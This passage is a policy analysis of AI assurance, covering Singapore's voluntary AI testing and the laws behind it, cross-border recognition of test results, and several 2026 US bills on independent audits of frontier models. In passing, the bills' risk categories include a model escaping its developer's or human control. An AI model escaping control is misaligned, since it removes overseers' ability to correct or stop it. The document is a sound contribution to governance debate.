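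The scope of a scheme matters as much as the legal benefit. The Great American AI Act draft would require audits only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The audits would cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a few specified ways, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. They would probably not cover the risk of a summariser causing 60 deaths by omitting patients' allergies, because that is not one of the specified ways.

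Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms to people and property. Hospital patients would therefore still depend mostly on whatever other laws apply.

### The laws behind Singapore's tests

Singapore tests AI applications to build trust in AI, and it has no general AI act. *Assurance as Infrastructure*, an August 2026 account by Lim How Khang of Singapore Management University, describes a system that depends on law much more than the lack of an act suggests. Singapore enforces laws on data protection, cybersecurity and online safety.

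The Personal Data Protection Commission has published its enforcement decisions since 2016, and it imposed penalties totalling S$1 million in a case involving the healthcare group SingHealth. In July 2025 the financial regulator collected S$27.45 million from nine institutions. In September 2025 the authorities ordered Meta to act against impersonation scams, and by early 2026 they had issued three more such directives, to Meta, Apple and Google.

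Parliament also passes narrow laws quickly when it finds a gap. In late 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates in online election advertising in about five weeks. A 2025 law lets the police order banks to restrict a customer's account if the police have reason to believe the customer will send money to a scammer. These laws weaken the argument that legislation is always too slow for AI, though a ban on one kind of advert is far easier to write than a safety standard for frontier models.

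The tests are the third part of the system. Most are voluntary, but they can become hard to avoid if a government agency, bank or insurer asks for them. Sometimes a regulator relaxes one rule in exchange for other safeguards. For example, selected public healthcare institutions can develop AI medical software without the usual licensing and registration if doctors oversee it, the institution vouches for its quality systems, and the regulator is notified before anyone uses it.

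If a summariser in a Singapore hospital leaked patients' records, the data protection commission could investigate the hospital, whether or not anyone had tested the tool. Lim's examples show that such regulators do act, but none involves a company punished because its AI system gave a wrong or dangerous answer. They are therefore weaker evidence about how the law would handle an invented diagnosis.

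Most AI harms happen in banks, clinics or workplaces that already have a regulator, but Lim also identifies a gap: a failure in a general model, or an AI-enabled cyberattack launched from abroad, may involve no organisation in Singapore that a regulator could hold responsible. Lim expects security agencies or future laws to deal with such cases. A small country's laws also have little influence on how foreign companies build frontier models. Singapore is therefore good evidence that voluntary tests can work alongside enforced laws, but not that they can replace laws for frontier models.

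### Will other countries accept Singapore's tests?

A company that sells an AI product in ten countries would rather test it once than ten times. Singapore has worked with the United States to align their frameworks, but matching the items in two frameworks does not oblige either country to accept the other's test results. That requires mutual recognition, under which each country accepts checks carried out in the other.

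The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) planned to sign its Digital Economy Framework Agreement in late 2026. Lim thinks the agreement's provisions on common standards could help countries accept each other's AI tests, but only if the final text covers testing. The agreement's cooperation on AI is also non-binding. Lim warns that if each country creates its own audits and labels instead, proving that a system is safe will become just another cost.

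To accept each other's test results, countries would have to trust each other's testers and agree on what counts as a pass. Singapore accredits testers but lets each organisation choose its own thresholds, so a hospital in Jakarta relying on a Singapore test would need to see the scores as well as the verdict. It would also need to know which languages the tester used, because the international exercises found that the same model could be much less safe in one language than another. In the EU, a Singapore test could provide evidence for a developer's technical documentation, but it would not replace assessment by a notified body where one is required.

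Mutual recognition can also spread low standards. If ten countries accept each other's certificates, a developer can get certified in the most lenient one. Countries could reduce this risk by retesting a random sample of products certified elsewhere and publishing how often the results differ.

### What the American proposals would require

No federal law in the United States requires outside assessment of frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Obernolte introduced its successor, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

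Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Anthropic's draft bill became public when Politico obtained it in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

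| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator? | Is testing compulsory? | What can a bad result trigger? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Yes, every six months for large developers | Reports to the government, then court action in some cases | Developers face fines for breaking the audit rules; IVOs are mostly immune from lawsuits |
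| FRONTIER Act | The developer, in the July text | Yes, including a yearly audit for large developers | A published summary; in the revised bill, the government could block a dangerous model | Developers face fines of up to $1 million a day per violation in the July text |
| MONITOR Act | Not reported, but IVOs do the testing | Yes, a model needs approval before release | The government can refuse approval | Not reported |
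| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, which uses its own evaluators | Yes, before internal use or release | The commerce secretary can block release | Developers, for unintended actions their models take against others |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Not reported, but developers may pay registered evaluators | Yes, periodically | A report within 72 hours if the risk is imminent; the government can block a model only in extreme cases | Not reported |

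The Great American AI Act draft would make audits compulsory without clearly requiring developers to act on them. Its verification section lists fines for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, failing to report or keep records, and misleading the government, but none for inadequate protection against catastrophe. After an audit, the developer must describe the corrective steps it has taken, "if any". The director could write regulations that require such steps, but otherwise a developer could receive a very poor assessment, report it accurately and avoid a fine.

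A verifier would have to alert the attorney general within seven days if a developer's failure to comply with the section posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The attorney general could then ask a court for an order. The draft is much less clear about what should happen if a model is dangerous even though its developer followed every procedure.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a different weakness. Its yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a developer could pass by writing a lax framework and following it. A developer that broke its framework could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Like Anthropic's draft, the bill bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but under either proposal an auditor could still hope to be hired again the next year. The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to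 Hashim and colleagues.

A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wants Congress to set such safety standards and make independent audits compulsory. In a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September, the coalition argues that transparency will fall short without binding standards. Fathom also wants the government to decide what counts as safe enough. Both therefore agree that verification needs a government-set standard, though they may disagree about how detailed that standard should be.

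The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to what the coalition wants. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them. Developers would no longer choose their own evaluators, but the government would have to recruit scarce experts and could face political pressure over a favoured company. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, well before most of the other measures.

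Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who thought a model would probably help someone build a weapon within two years might not be able to call that risk imminent.

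Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft AI bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic replied that the bill reflects policies it has advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft.

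The proposals also differ on whether states may keep stricter rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

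None of these proposals is likely to become law this year. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

The White House's SI Force has set an earlier deadline, telling developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Congress has not yet decided what would make those auditors independent, or what a developer must do if they find its model dangerous.
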